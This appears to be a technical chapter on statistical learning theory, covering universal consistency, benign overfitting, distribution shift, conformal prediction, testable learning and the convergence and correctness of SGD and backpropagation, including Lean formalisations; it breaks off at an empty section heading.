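Nobody knew whether a universally consistent learner existed until Stone (1977) proved in *Consistent Nonparametric Regression* that the k-nearest-neighbour rule is one. This very simple rule finds the k training examples closest to a new input and takes a majority vote of their labels. If each input is a list of d numbers, the rule is universally consistent as long as k grows without limit and k/n shrinks to zero as the number of training examples, n, grows. Setting k to about √n meets both conditions.

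An example from *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) shows why k has to grow. Suppose every input has the label "yes" with probability 0.9, so the Bayes error is 10%. With k = 1, the rule is wrong when either the neighbour's label or the new input's label is "no", but not both. That happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, however many examples there are. The error falls to 12.2% with k = 3 and to 10.02% with k = 11. The other condition keeps the vote local, because distant examples would always take part if k were a fixed share of n.

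The proof is easy when the probability of "yes" varies continuously with the input, because the nearest neighbours get closer as data are added and averaging more votes cancels out the noise. For a general distribution, a theorem of Nikolai Luzin provides a set K that has probability above 1 − ε and on which the probability of "yes" is continuous. The proof could still fail if the few inputs outside K were neighbours of nearly every other input. Stone ruled this out with a geometric lemma. On a line, a point can be among the k nearest neighbours of at most 2k others, k on each side, and in d dimensions the limit is k times a constant that depends only on d. Inputs outside K therefore supply only a small share of the votes on average, as *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension* (2020) explains.

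Universal consistency doesn't guarantee how fast a learner's error approaches the Bayes error. Suppose a learner gets n training examples, drawn from a million times n equally likely inputs whose labels were fixed by tossing coins. The Bayes error is zero, but as in the university example, the learner can only guess the labels it hasn't seen, so for some labelling its error is close to 50%. Luc Devroye proved a stronger result in 1982. However slowly a sequence of small numbers falls to zero, for every learner there is a distribution on which its expected error falls no faster.

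A rate of convergence requires assumptions about the distribution. *Consistent Window Estimation in Nonparametric Regression* (Spiegelman and Sacks, 1980) extended Stone's result to a method that averages all the examples within a certain distance, but obtained a rate only under restrictions. A common restriction is that the probability of "yes" changes at a bounded rate as the input moves. The best achievable squared error in estimating that probability then falls in proportion to n^(−2/(d+2)). Halving this error takes 4 times as much data when d = 2, 64 times as much when d = 10, and about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as much when d = 100.

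### Where a universal learner exists

Stone's lemma depends on the geometry of finite-dimensional space, and the nearest-neighbour rule fails in some infinite-dimensional spaces. Hanneke, Kontorovich and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Bayes consistency in metric spaces*, asked which sets with a distance between points have any universally consistent learner.

The algorithm OptiNet thins out the training set until the remaining points are at least some distance γ apart. It gives each remaining point the majority label of the training examples that are closer to it than to any other remaining point, and it labels a new input by the nearest remaining point. It tries every distance between two training points as γ and keeps the one with the lowest error bound. The bound is lower for classifiers that need fewer of the training points, much as the bounds for compressed networks are lower for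 networks with shorter descriptions.

A space is separable if some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point in it. It is essentially separable if every probability distribution on it puts all its probability on a separable part. Hanneke and colleagues proved that OptiNet is universally consistent in every essentially separable space, and that no learner is universally consistent in any other space.

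Whether any other space exists is a question about axioms. The simplest candidate is the interval [0, 1] with a distance of 1 between any two different numbers. Every subset is then measurable, and only countable parts are separable. So the space fails to be essentially separable exactly when some distribution gives a probability to every set of numbers and probability zero to each single number. Ordinary length doesn't qualify, because some sets have no length. ZFC, if consistent, can't prove that such a distribution exists on any set, however large. Nobody has disproved it either, and most set theorists believe the question is independent of ZFC. The continuum hypothesis would rule out such distributions on [0, 1], though not on larger sets.

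The impossibility proof is short when the smallest set with such a distribution is no larger than the continuum. Hanneke and colleagues find as many candidate rules as the set has points, with any two candidates differing on at least a share ε of inputs. They then draw the true rule at random from these candidates so that each has probability zero. For a given infinite sequence of inputs, the learner can return only countably many rules, because there are countably many finite strings of labels. Each returned rule is closer than ε/2 to at most one candidate. These countably many candidates have total probability zero, so with probability one the error never falls below ε/2. A separate argument covers larger sets.

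Hart's objection to the EMX result doesn't apply to the result of Hanneke and colleagues, because they require learners to be measurable. Their result doesn't affect ordinary data, since texts, images and lists of real numbers all form separable spaces.

### Networks that fit the noise

A network of fixed size can express only some rules, so a consistent method has to use larger networks as the data grow. Halbert White proved consistency for such a method in regression in 1990, and András Faragó and Gábor Lugosi did so in classification in 1993. But *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent* (2020) points out that their results may apply only to training procedures that would take too long to run. It proves that gradient descent from a common kind of random starting point is not universally consistent for networks with one hidden layer and the activation function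 max(0, x), known as ReLU. For some data with a single input, training can't move the bends in the network's output far enough from zero, so the network fits a straight line to a curve.

Other ways of setting up the training do give universal consistency. Drews and Kohler (2022), in *On the universal consistency of an over-parametrized deep neural network estimate*, proved it for many small networks running in parallel, with specially chosen starting weights and step sizes. A follow-up, *Analysis of the expected L₂ error of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2023), removed the need for a penalty on large weights. Its theorem requires the number of small networks to grow faster than n^(2d+2), which is n²² for ten inputs. With so many networks, some have suitable inner weights by chance and training only has to combine them, which the paper describes as guessing representations instead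 of learning them.

Large networks often fit every training label, including the wrong ones. The single-nearest-neighbour rule does the same, and its error is 18% when the lowest possible error, the Bayes error, is 10%. This is tempered overfitting, in which the excess error is roughly proportional to the noise. Overfitting is benign if the error still approaches the Bayes error, and catastrophic if even a little noise ruins the predictions.

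*Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) finds benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting in one simple method, a vote of all the training examples, each weighted by 1/distance^β. In d dimensions, overfitting is benign only when β is exactly d. It is tempered for larger β, because the nearest points dominate the vote, and it can be catastrophic for smaller β.

*Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) reports that researchers had previously proved benign overfitting for linear classifiers only in rather specialised settings. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all the results on neural networks require far more input coordinates than training examples. CIFAR-10 does not meet this condition, since it has 50,000 training images with 3,072 numbers each. The same paper shows that, in a fixed dimension,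 choosing nearly the smoothest function that passes through noisy points leaves an excess error that does not vanish as the number of points grows.

In *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025) proved that a network's training error and excess error can both tend to zero as the number of training examples grows. Their inputs are uniform on a sphere and their outputs lie between −1 and 1. A few of the hidden units start with ordinary random weights, and each of the others responds at first only to inputs in a tiny patch of the sphere. During training, the ordinary units learn a smooth estimate of the true function, and the local ones add a narrow spike at each training point to fit its noise. With 100,000 examples on a sphere in three dimensions and a failure probability of 5%, the spikes have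 a radius of less than a millionth and together change the prediction at a new input by at most about 0.0002 in root mean square.

This depends on the unusual starting weights. Very wide networks whose weights barely move during training behave like kernel methods, which predict by comparing a new input with the training inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. Park and colleagues cite proofs that several standard kernels, including some derived from neural networks, are inconsistent in a fixed dimension when they fit noisy data exactly. Their own proof also assumes that the weights barely move, so it doesn't cover networks that learn new features.

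### Dependent data

Almost all learning theory assumes that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), an assumption criticized in the online notebook *Learning Theory (Formal, Computational or Statistical)*. But successive video frames depend on one another, and so do daily readings from one patient. Such examples give less precise estimates than the same number of independent ones, as do test questions that come in groups.

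When the dependence between examples fades quickly with time, researchers can still prove most finite-sample bounds, but with a smaller effective number of examples. They split the sequence into blocks and use only every other block, so that the blocks they keep are nearly independent. The number of blocks kept then replaces the number of examples in the bounds.

A much weaker assumption is that the sequence is stationary and ergodic. It is stationary if its probabilities don't change over time, and ergodic if the long-run frequencies in a single sequence match those probabilities. Suppose a single coin toss decides which of two hospitals supplies every example. The sequence is stationary but not ergodic, because it contains no examples from the other hospital.

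Terrence Adams and Andrew Nobel proved in 2010 that uniform convergence holds for every stationary ergodic sequence if the class of rules is countable and has finite VC dimension. Minimising the training error therefore still works in the limit, but at no guaranteed rate. Nobel had shown in 1999 that Stone's theorem doesn't extend to all stationary ergodic sequences of inputs and labels, because no learner is consistent for all of them. *Strongly-Consistent Nonparametric Forecasting and Regression for Stationary Ergodic Sequences* (2007) gives a method that is consistent if the expected output also changes at a bounded rate as the input moves.

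### When the distribution changes

Now suppose the examples are independent but the model is deployed on data from a different distribution. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. One such event is the set of input-label pairs that the model gets wrong, so if the distance is 0.3, a model with a true error of 2% on the training distribution can have an error of up to 32% in deployment.

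The worst case can occur. A hospital might buy a second scanner whose images the model always misreads. If these images replace scans that the model read correctly, and those made up 30% of the total, its error rises from 2% to 32%.

No one can estimate the total variation distance between arbitrary distributions from finite samples. It also counts differences that don't matter. If all the pixel values are even in one set of photographs and odd in another, the distance is 1, although people would see no difference. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, therefore count only events of the form "these two rules disagree", for two rules in the hypothesis class. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and deployment distributions give to such an event. For every rule h in the class,

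deployment error of h ≤ training-distribution error of h + D + λ

where λ is the smallest total, over all rules in the class, of a rule's errors on the two distributions.

To prove this, let h* be the rule that attains λ. When h is wrong in deployment, either h* is wrong too or the two rules disagree. The probability that they disagree is at most D higher in deployment than on the training distribution. On the training distribution, they disagree only if at least one of them is wrong, so that probability is at most the sum of their errors. Adding these up gives the bound.

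A developer can estimate D without labels from deployment by training a second classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. If the best classifier of the right form misclassifies 45% of each kind, D is about 10 points. But finding the best one is usually intractable, and a worse one gives too low an estimate of D. The theorem also adds an allowance for sampling error, which is about 7 points at 95% confidence if the hypothesis class has VC dimension 10 and there are a million inputs from each distribution.

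The term λ can't be estimated this way, because it depends on the labels in deployment. If a hospital changes its definition of a disease, the X-rays may look exactly as before, so D is zero, but the old answers are now wrong and λ is large.

Many methods assume covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the probability of each label for a given input does not. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved that this assumption can replace neither a small D nor a small λ. Suppose the training inputs are the odd multiples of a tiny number, all with the label 0, and the deployment inputs are the even multiples. The rules are thresholds, which give the label 1 to every number below some point and 0 to the rest. D is tiny because the two sets of points interleave. Covariate shift holds whatever the deployment labels are, since no input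 occurs in both sets. The deployment labels might all be 0 or all be 1, and the learner gets the same data in both cases. However much data it has and whatever rule it returns, its errors in the two cases add up to 1, so in one of them it does no better than guessing.

Giving more weight to training examples that resemble the deployment data is a popular remedy when the data change, but it can increase error. Suppose a rule predicts 1 below a threshold and 0 above it. The training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with the label 0 from 0.85 to 0.95 and 1 elsewhere. The threshold with the lowest training error is 0.85, which is wrong only for inputs above 0.95. Now suppose all the deployment inputs are above 0.95. If their label is still 1, the unweighted threshold gets every one wrong, and reweighting reduces the error to about zero. If their label has changed to 0, the unweighted threshold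 gets every one right, and reweighting makes it get every one wrong. The training data and the deployment inputs are the same in both cases, so the learner can't use them to determine whether reweighting will help.

Labelling data from deployment avoids these problems. With 1,000 labelled examples from the new distribution, Hoeffding's inequality puts a fixed model's measured error within 4.3 percentage points of its true error on that distribution, however the data have changed.

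### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, returns a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Its only assumption about the data is that they are exchangeable, meaning that the examples, including the new one, are equally probable in every order. I.i.d. data are exchangeable, and so are data from a hospital chosen by a coin toss, as long as the new patient comes from the same hospital.

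The simplest version starts with a finished model, for example one that predicts blood pressure, and 999 patients who were not in its training data. Let q be the 900th smallest of the model's errors on these patients, ignoring sign. For a new patient, the prediction set is the interval from q below the model's prediction to q above it. By exchangeability, the new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so with probability 90% it is one of the 900 smallest and the interval contains the true value. This holds for any model, though a bad model gives wide intervals.

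The original version needs no separate patients. It tries each possible answer for the new input, retrains the model with that answer included, and keeps the answer if the resulting error is not unusually large. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, describe this as a test of exchangeability that rejects an answer only if it makes the data look non-exchangeable. They also proved that, for any given distribution, the method with the smallest sets on average, among all methods valid for exchangeable data, is a conformal method that ranks answers by their probability density given the input. A developer has to estimate this density. If the estimate is bad, the sets get larger, but the guarantee still holds.

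The 90% is an average over patients. The intervals could be right for everyone in nine tenths of the population and wrong for everyone else. A doctor would prefer 90% for each kind of patient, but no useful method can guarantee that for every distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that if no single input has positive probability, a method with such a guarantee must include each possible answer, at every input, with probability at least 90%. This is because the distribution could be different in a region around one patient that is too small for any of the n examples to fall into. The method can't detect the difference, so it has to allow for any answer there. For numerical answers, its intervals have infinite expected length.

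Weakening the guarantee helps only partly. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) shows that guaranteeing 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 1% of the population takes intervals about as wide as those needed for 99.9% coverage overall. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) instead limits an average of the failure rates that gives extra weight to high ones. Another option is to assume that the errors, after suitable rescaling, have the same distribution for every input. Then 90% coverage on average is also 90% coverage for each input. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) builds on this idea.

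*Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) also covers models that keep learning. Each example first tests the current model and then helps to train the next one, so no data are set aside. Exchangeability alone guarantees only about 80% coverage when the target is 90%, and the paper shows that this guarantee can't be improved. Coverage is close to 90% if single examples have little effect on the model.

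Conformal prediction does not protect against a change in the distribution. If the new data differ from the old by a total variation distance of 0.3, coverage can fall from 90% to 60%, by the same argument as for the error rate. For data that are not exchangeable, *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) proves coverage only in the long run.

### Certify or reject

A learner can also be allowed to refuse. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) defined this approach in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*. The learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs, and it either returns a rule or rejects the deployment data. It must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

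- If it returns a rule, the rule's error in deployment is at most ε.
- If the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it returns a rule.

The second condition prevents the learner from rejecting everything. The deployment inputs can be arbitrary, but the basic version assumes that one rule in the class labels both sets perfectly, so λ is zero.

For example, suppose the inputs are points in the plane, the training inputs follow a Gaussian distribution around the origin, and the true rule is a straight boundary through the origin. The training data might determine the boundary's direction to within one degree. That settles the right label for every point except those within one degree of the learner's estimated boundary, which make up 4/360, or about 1.1%, of the training distribution. The learner counts the deployment inputs in this uncertain region. If there are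 few, its rule must be accurate in deployment, however the other inputs are distributed. If 20% of the deployment inputs lie there, it rejects.

For richer classes, the learner compares the training and deployment inputs by their moments, which are averages of products of input coordinates. The squared difference between two low-degree polynomials is also a low-degree polynomial, so if the moments match, its average is nearly the same on both sets of inputs. If one such polynomial is always below the true rule, another is always above it, and the two are close on the training inputs, then they must also be close in deployment. Because the rule lies between them, they determine its output on most deployment inputs.

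The method gives fast algorithms for only some classes. For convex sets with Gaussian training inputs, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan proved that any such learner needs time exponential in the dimension d, while ordinary PAC learning takes time roughly exponential in √d. They also proved that when no rule is perfect on both distributions, the guaranteed error must grow in proportion to λ. Such a learner can therefore detect harmful changes in the inputs, but not a change in how inputs are labeled.

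Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to neural networks in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*. Their algorithms handle networks of any fixed depth whose activation functions change at a bounded rate, if extreme training inputs are rare enough. For one hidden layer of sigmoid units and bounded training inputs that meet a further technical condition, the running time is polynomial. For general networks, it grows exponentially with 1/ε and with the number of units in the first layer. The algorithms fit a kernel method that predicts about as well as the best network in the class, so they don't certify a network already trained by gradient descent.

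Rejecting a whole dataset is wasteful if only some of the inputs are unfamiliar. In an older model, PQ learning, the learner rejects inputs one at a time. It must accept nearly all inputs from the training distribution, and it must rarely accept a deployment input and then mislabel it. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that learning with whole-dataset rejection and PQ learning are equally hard, up to a polynomial factor, when nothing is assumed about either distribution. A learner that rejects the deployment data has found some way to tell them from the training data. The proof strengthens this ability step by step until the learner can reject only the inputs in regions where deployment inputs are common and training inputs are rare.

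The equivalence also shows why a fast learner of either kind for flat boundaries is hard to find without assumptions about the training inputs. Such a learner would yield a fast algorithm for learning logical formulas written as an "or" of "and"s, a problem that had been open for decades. Klivans, Patel and colleagues avoid this difficulty by letting the learner choose inputs and ask for their labels before it sees the deployment data. Their algorithm for flat boundaries is fast and makes no assumptions about either distribution of inputs.

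By November 2026 the idea had spread beyond learning. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) applies it to checking whether labelled data are consistent with any flat boundary, and recommends that algorithms in general test the assumptions their guarantees depend on.

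## Does training converge, and does backpropagation compute the gradient?

Learning theory often assumes an algorithm that finds the rule with the lowest training error, but gradient descent only takes small steps that should lower the training loss. An engineer who uses it therefore also assumes that the loss will level off and that backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss.

Write L(w) for the average loss on the training set when the parameters are w, and ∇L(w) for its gradient. Gradient descent repeats the step

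w ← w − α∇L(w)

where the developer chooses the step size α. Computing the gradient on millions of examples at every step would be slow, so most developers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes it on a small batch drawn at random. The batch gradient is noisy, but its average over all possible batches is the true gradient.

Backpropagation works backwards through the program that computes the loss. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight w = 3, the input is 2, the right answer is 5, and the loss is the squared error. The program computes 3 × 2 = 6, then 6 − 5 = 1, then 1² = 1. In reverse order, the slopes of these steps are 2 for squaring at the value 1, 1 for subtracting 5, and 2 for multiplying w by the input. Backpropagation multiplies these slopes to get 4, so raising w by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.004. If a number feeds into several later operations,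 backpropagation adds up the contributions from each.

Kakade and Lee (2018) recall in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs* that, for programs built from additions and multiplications, backpropagation computes the loss and all its slopes in at most five times the time it takes to compute the loss alone, however many parameters there are. Measuring the slopes by changing one parameter at a time would take a separate run of the program for each parameter.

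### The Robbins–Siegmund theorem

Suppose the curvature of L, the rate at which its slope changes, is never more than β in any direction. Then for any step −αg,

L(w − αg) ≤ L(w) − α ∇L(w)·g + (βα²/2)|g|²

With the exact gradient, g = ∇L(w), the loss falls by at least α(1 − βα/2)|∇L(w)|². It therefore falls at every step if α is below 2/β, until the gradient is zero. With a noisy gradient the loss can rise, and the standard tool is a theorem that Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund published in 1971. Neri and Powell (2024), in *A Quantitative Robbins-Siegmund Theorem*, state it for non-negative random quantities Xₙ, Aₙ, Bₙ and Cₙ with finite means, whose values depend only on what has happened up to step n. Suppose that the sums of all the Aₙ and of all the Cₙ are finite with probability 1, and that

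E[Xₙ₊₁ | history up to step n] ≤ (1 + Aₙ)Xₙ − Bₙ + Cₙ

Then, with probability 1, Xₙ converges and the sum of all the Bₙ is finite.

To apply this to SGD, let Xₙ be the loss L(wₙ), which is non-negative, and let αₙ be the step size at step n. If the batch gradient has variance at most σ² and αₙ is at most 1/β, averaging the inequality for a single step gives

E[L(wₙ₊₁) | history] ≤ L(wₙ) − (αₙ/2)|∇L(wₙ)|² + (βσ²/2)αₙ²

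So Aₙ is zero, Bₙ is the term with the gradient and Cₙ is the last term. The theorem applies if the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum. The loss then converges with probability 1, and so does the sum of the αₙ|∇L(wₙ)|². If the step sizes themselves have an infinite sum, as they do when αₙ = c/n, the gradient must come arbitrarily close to zero. If it stayed above some fixed size, the sum of the αₙ|∇L(wₙ)|² would be infinite. A further argument shows that the gradient tends to zero.

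If every Aₙ and Cₙ is zero, the proof treats Xₙ as the fortune of a gambler who plays at even or unfavourable odds and can't go into debt. Joseph Doob showed that such a fortune rises from below a to above b at most a/(b − a) times on average. With probability 1 it therefore crosses each gap only finitely often, so it converges. Dividing Xₙ by the product of the factors (1 + Aᵢ) and subtracting the accumulated errors Cᵢ, rescaled in the same way, reduces the general case to this one. The odds remain even or unfavourable after adding the accumulated Bᵢ, so that total converges too.

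### How long is "eventually"?

The theorem doesn't bound how long convergence takes. For any N, a sequence that equals 1 for the first N steps and 0 afterwards satisfies every condition with Aₙ, Bₙ and Cₙ all zero.

Even for one explicit convergent sequence, there may be no algorithm that computes when it gets within a given distance of its limit. Ernst Specker found the first example in 1949. Suppose all computer programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The nth term of the sequence is 1 minus the sum of 2^(−i) over every program i up to n that stops within n steps. A computer can calculate every term, and the sequence converges because it never rises or goes below zero. Now suppose an algorithm could compute, for each k, a step at which the sequence is less than 2^(−k) from its limit. None of the first k programs could stop after that step, because the sequence would then fall by at least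 2^(−k). The algorithm could therefore be used to decide which programs stop, which Turing proved impossible. For the same reason, the theorem that bounded monotone sequences have limits needs the axioms of ACA₀.

Instead of a bound on when a sequence settles for good, logicians can use a property that Terence Tao called metastability. A sequence is metastable if, for every tolerance ε > 0 and every function g, there is some n for which the terms from n to n + g(n) all lie within ε of one another. This is equivalent to convergence, but it often comes with an explicit bound on n. For example, suppose a loss starts at 2, never rises and never goes below zero, and an engineer wants 1,000 steps in a row during which it moves by less than 0.1. If the engineer divides the run into stretches of 1,000 steps, at most 20 of them can contain a drop of 0.1 or more, so at least one of the first 21 is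 stable, whatever the loss function. The engineer can't conclude that training is over, however, because the loss may fall again after the stable stretch.

Proof mining is a branch of logic that extracts such bounds from proofs that seem to contain no numerical information. *On Quantitative Convergence for Stochastic Processes* (Neri and Powell, 2024) applies it to random sequences like the gambler's fortune. If the initial mean is below K, the number of stretches to examine is at most c(K/(λε))², where λ is the allowed probability of failure and c is at most 200 for non-negative sequences. With K = 2, ε = 0.1, λ = 0.05 and c = 200, the bound is 32 million stretches, compared with 21 for a loss that never rises.

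Neri and Powell extended the bound to the full Robbins–Siegmund theorem. The extended bound depends only on bounds for the initial mean, the product of the factors (1 + Aₙ) and the sum of the Cₙ. They also showed that a quantity such as the squared gradient first falls below ε by the time the step sizes add up to an amount proportional to 1/ε. With steps of size c/n, the sum of the first n steps grows only like c ln n, so the bound on the number of steps is exponential in 1/ε.

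Bounding the time after which the error stays below ε requires another assumption. Neri, Pischke and Powell (2025), in *An Abstract Effective Convergence Theorem for Stochastic Processes*, treat Xₙ as the distance from the only solution of a problem, and assume that a point which nearly solves the problem must be near that solution. In the simplest case, the product of the factors (1 + Aₙ) is at most some K. Suppose the remaining errors Cₙ have a total mean below ε/(2K). Once the mean of Xₙ also falls below ε/(2K), it stays below ε, because the current distance and future errors together can grow to a mean of at most K(ε/(2K) + ε/(2K)). Bounds on the time needed to meet each condition give a full rate of convergence, in the mean and with probability 1. They note that metastability-type bounds are the best possible without some assumption of this kind. Neural networks don't usually have a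 unique solution, since swapping two hidden units gives different weights that compute the same function.

### Convergence proofs in Lean

Convergence proofs for learning algorithms are easy to get wrong. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, cites a major result in a published reinforcement-learning paper that its own erratum suggests is entirely wrong, and a gap in a standard textbook. In reinforcement learning, a program acts in a sequence of states and receives rewards. Q-learning, one of the oldest algorithms, keeps a table q of the total future reward it expects from each action in each state. After action a in state s brings reward r and leads to state s′, it updates one entry:

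q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + αₜ( r + γ max_b q(s′, b) − q(s, a) )

where γ, a number below 1, gives less weight to later rewards. Zhang proved in Lean that the table converges to the optimal values with probability 1. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and a fixed way of choosing actions. It must be possible to get from every state–action pair to every other, without a fixed cycle. The step sizes are 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1, a range that comes from the proof technique and not from the algorithm. Zhang also proved convergence for linear temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of each state as a weighted sum of its features.

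The main difficulty is that each state depends on the one before, so the errors don't average to zero given the past. Zhang groups the steps into blocks. Over a long enough block, the starting state has almost no effect on the final state, so a special case of the Robbins–Siegmund theorem applies to the sequence of blocks. A formula for the expected value of a quantity several steps ahead, which people consider obvious, took about 1,000 lines of Lean, a tenth of the project.

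In November 2025, Zhang judged that language models couldn't do this kind of work alone or with little help. By September 2026, Wang, Li and Yuan (*ProofLoom*, 2026) had a system of language-model agents that automatically turns a published algorithm, theorem and proof into a complete Lean version. Across 33 developments in stochastic optimisation, it wrote 490,693 lines and proved every step. Human reviewers scored fifteen of these tasks, giving averages of 6.3 out of 7 for textbook algorithms and 6.4 for research algorithms. The system uses other language models to judge whether each formal statement matches the published one, and Wang and colleagues warn that repeated errors in these judgements can change a theorem's meaning.

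The work also exposed 28 errors, gaps and mismatches in the published sources. One is in the generalisation theorem for sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for parameters whose neighbours also have low loss. The theorem assumes that random changes of typical size ρ to the parameters don't lower the average loss on new data, but its proof needs this to hold for a smaller size σ. Wang and colleagues found a loss that meets the stated assumption but not the one the proof needs. Its value is 0.4 at the chosen parameter, and it averages 0.473 under changes of size ρ = 2 and 0.382 under the smaller changes. The repaired version states the assumption for σ.

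Other systems look for new theorems. In *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research*, Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta (2026) combined numerical search, language models and Lean to find a gradient method for convex functions, which have no poor local minima. After N steps, the squared length of the gradient is at most a constant divided by (N + 1)⁴, and the constant is smaller than the previous best by a factor of about 1.35. Neural network losses are not convex, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

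### When the slope is wrong

All these proofs assume that the algorithm receives the right slopes, at least on average. The common activation function ReLU(x) = max(0, x) has slope 0 for negative x and slope 1 for positive x, but no slope at 0, where its graph has a corner. Software has to return a value there, and the libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch return 0.

The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x for every x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But the software assigns ReLU a slope of 0 at 0, so backpropagation at x = 0 computes 0 + 0 = 0. Kakade and Lee show that no other convention fixes the problem. Using 1/2 would give the right slope for this function, but ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x) also equals x, and getting its slope right requires a value s with s² + s = 1, which is about 0.618.

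Backpropagation can return a gradient that is wrong by any amount. *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning* (Bolte and Pauwels, 2020) gives a program that always outputs 0 but whose computed slope at 0 is 1. Adding a multiple of this program to any other leaves the outputs unchanged and makes the software return any chosen slope at any chosen point. Two programs for the same function can therefore have different computed gradients, because backpropagation acts on the program. For example, subtracting the paper's program from x creates an artificial stationary point at 0, where gradient descent would stop although the true slope is 1.

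*On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (2020) examines the usual defence of backpropagation, which assumes, not quite correctly, that a program hits corners (points where a function has no derivative) with probability zero. In ReLU(ReLU(x)), the outer ReLU is at its corner for every negative x. The computed slope is still right there, but only because the inner slope is 0, which makes the product 0 whatever slope the outer ReLU contributes. A proof has to show that something similar keeps the computed gradient right everywhere except on a set of parameters with volume zero.

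A further complication is that computers can represent only finitely many numbers, and a finite set always has volume zero. For this case, *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (2023) shows that backpropagation is correct wherever the network has a gradient with respect to its parameters, provided every layer has biases, the adjustable constants added before the activation function. Roughly, if a unit's input is at a corner of its activation function, changing the unit's bias can move the input off the corner in either direction. If the network's output still has a gradient there, the unit can't be affecting the output. This result accounts for the limited set of values the parameters can take, but not for rounding during the calculation. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) reports that PyTorch gives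 non-zero slopes for the difference between two programs that both compute the largest of four numbers.

### Why tame functions behave

A theory of training on functions with corners needs a replacement for the gradient, which doesn't exist at a corner. The usual choice is the Clarke subdifferential, the set of all limits of gradients at nearby points, together with all weighted averages of those limits. For ReLU at 0, it is the interval from 0 to 1. A point is called stationary if its Clarke subdifferential contains zero. But the subdifferential of a sum isn't always the sum of the subdifferentials. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its subdifferential at 0 contains only 1, but adding the intervals for its two terms gives everything from 0 to 2.

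Bolte and Pauwels (2019), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, introduced a looser notion that does follow them. A field D assigns a set of vectors to each point. It is conservative for a function f if, for every path w(t) that can be recovered by integrating its velocity w′(t), and at almost every time t,

d/dt f(w(t)) = v · w′(t) for every v in D(w(t))

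For the function x, the conservative field D can be {1} everywhere except at 0, where it is {0, 1}. A path that only passes through 0 spends no time there. If a path stays at 0, its velocity is zero, so both slopes give the right rate of change. Bolte and Pauwels proved that a conservative field equals the gradient except on a set of volume zero, and that sums and compositions of conservative fields are conservative. So if each elementary operation in a program has a conservative field, backpropagation computes one for the whole program.

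Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions*, had already proved convergence for SGD with true Clarke subgradients. Their theorem assumes that:

- the step sizes have an infinite sum and their squares have a finite sum
- the noise has mean zero, and its variance grows at a controlled rate
- the parameters stay bounded
- the loss has bounded slopes near each point and is definable in an o-minimal structure

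Then, with probability 1, every limit point of the parameters is stationary. As the steps shrink, the run follows a continuous path of descent more and more closely, and the loss falls along that path until the path reaches a stationary point.

Without the definability condition, the result can be trivial. Some sets of real numbers fill part of the length of every interval but never all of it. Let f(x) be the length of the part of such a set between 0 and x. This function always increases, but slopes of 0 and 1 both occur near every point. Its Clarke subdifferential is therefore the interval from 0 to 1 everywhere, and since that interval contains 0, every point counts as stationary.

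O-minimality, the assumption that also gives definable networks a finite VC dimension, excludes this function. The set of points where a definable function on the line has slope 1 is a finite union of points and intervals, so the slope can't keep switching. In higher dimensions, the parameter space divides into finitely many smooth pieces that fit together neatly, and the loss is smooth on each piece. The Clarke subgradients at a point all have the same component along the piece, though their other components may differ. At almost every time, a path moves along the piece it is on, because the moments when it touches a piece while heading off it are isolated. All the subgradients therefore give the same rate of change along the path, so the Clarke subdifferential is a conservative field. Definability also ensures that the loss takes only finitely many values at stationary points, so a run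 can't drift forever through a continuous range of such values.

Bolte and Pauwels analyzed SGD with the slopes that backpropagation returns, for losses built piecewise from arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms. If the parameters stay bounded and the step sizes shrink faster than 1/log n, the loss converges, though possibly at an artificial stationary point. But if the starting point and the overall scale of the step sizes are chosen at random, then with probability one the run never lands exactly where backpropagation is wrong, and all its limit points are stationary in Clarke's sense.

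### Training beyond the step-size limit

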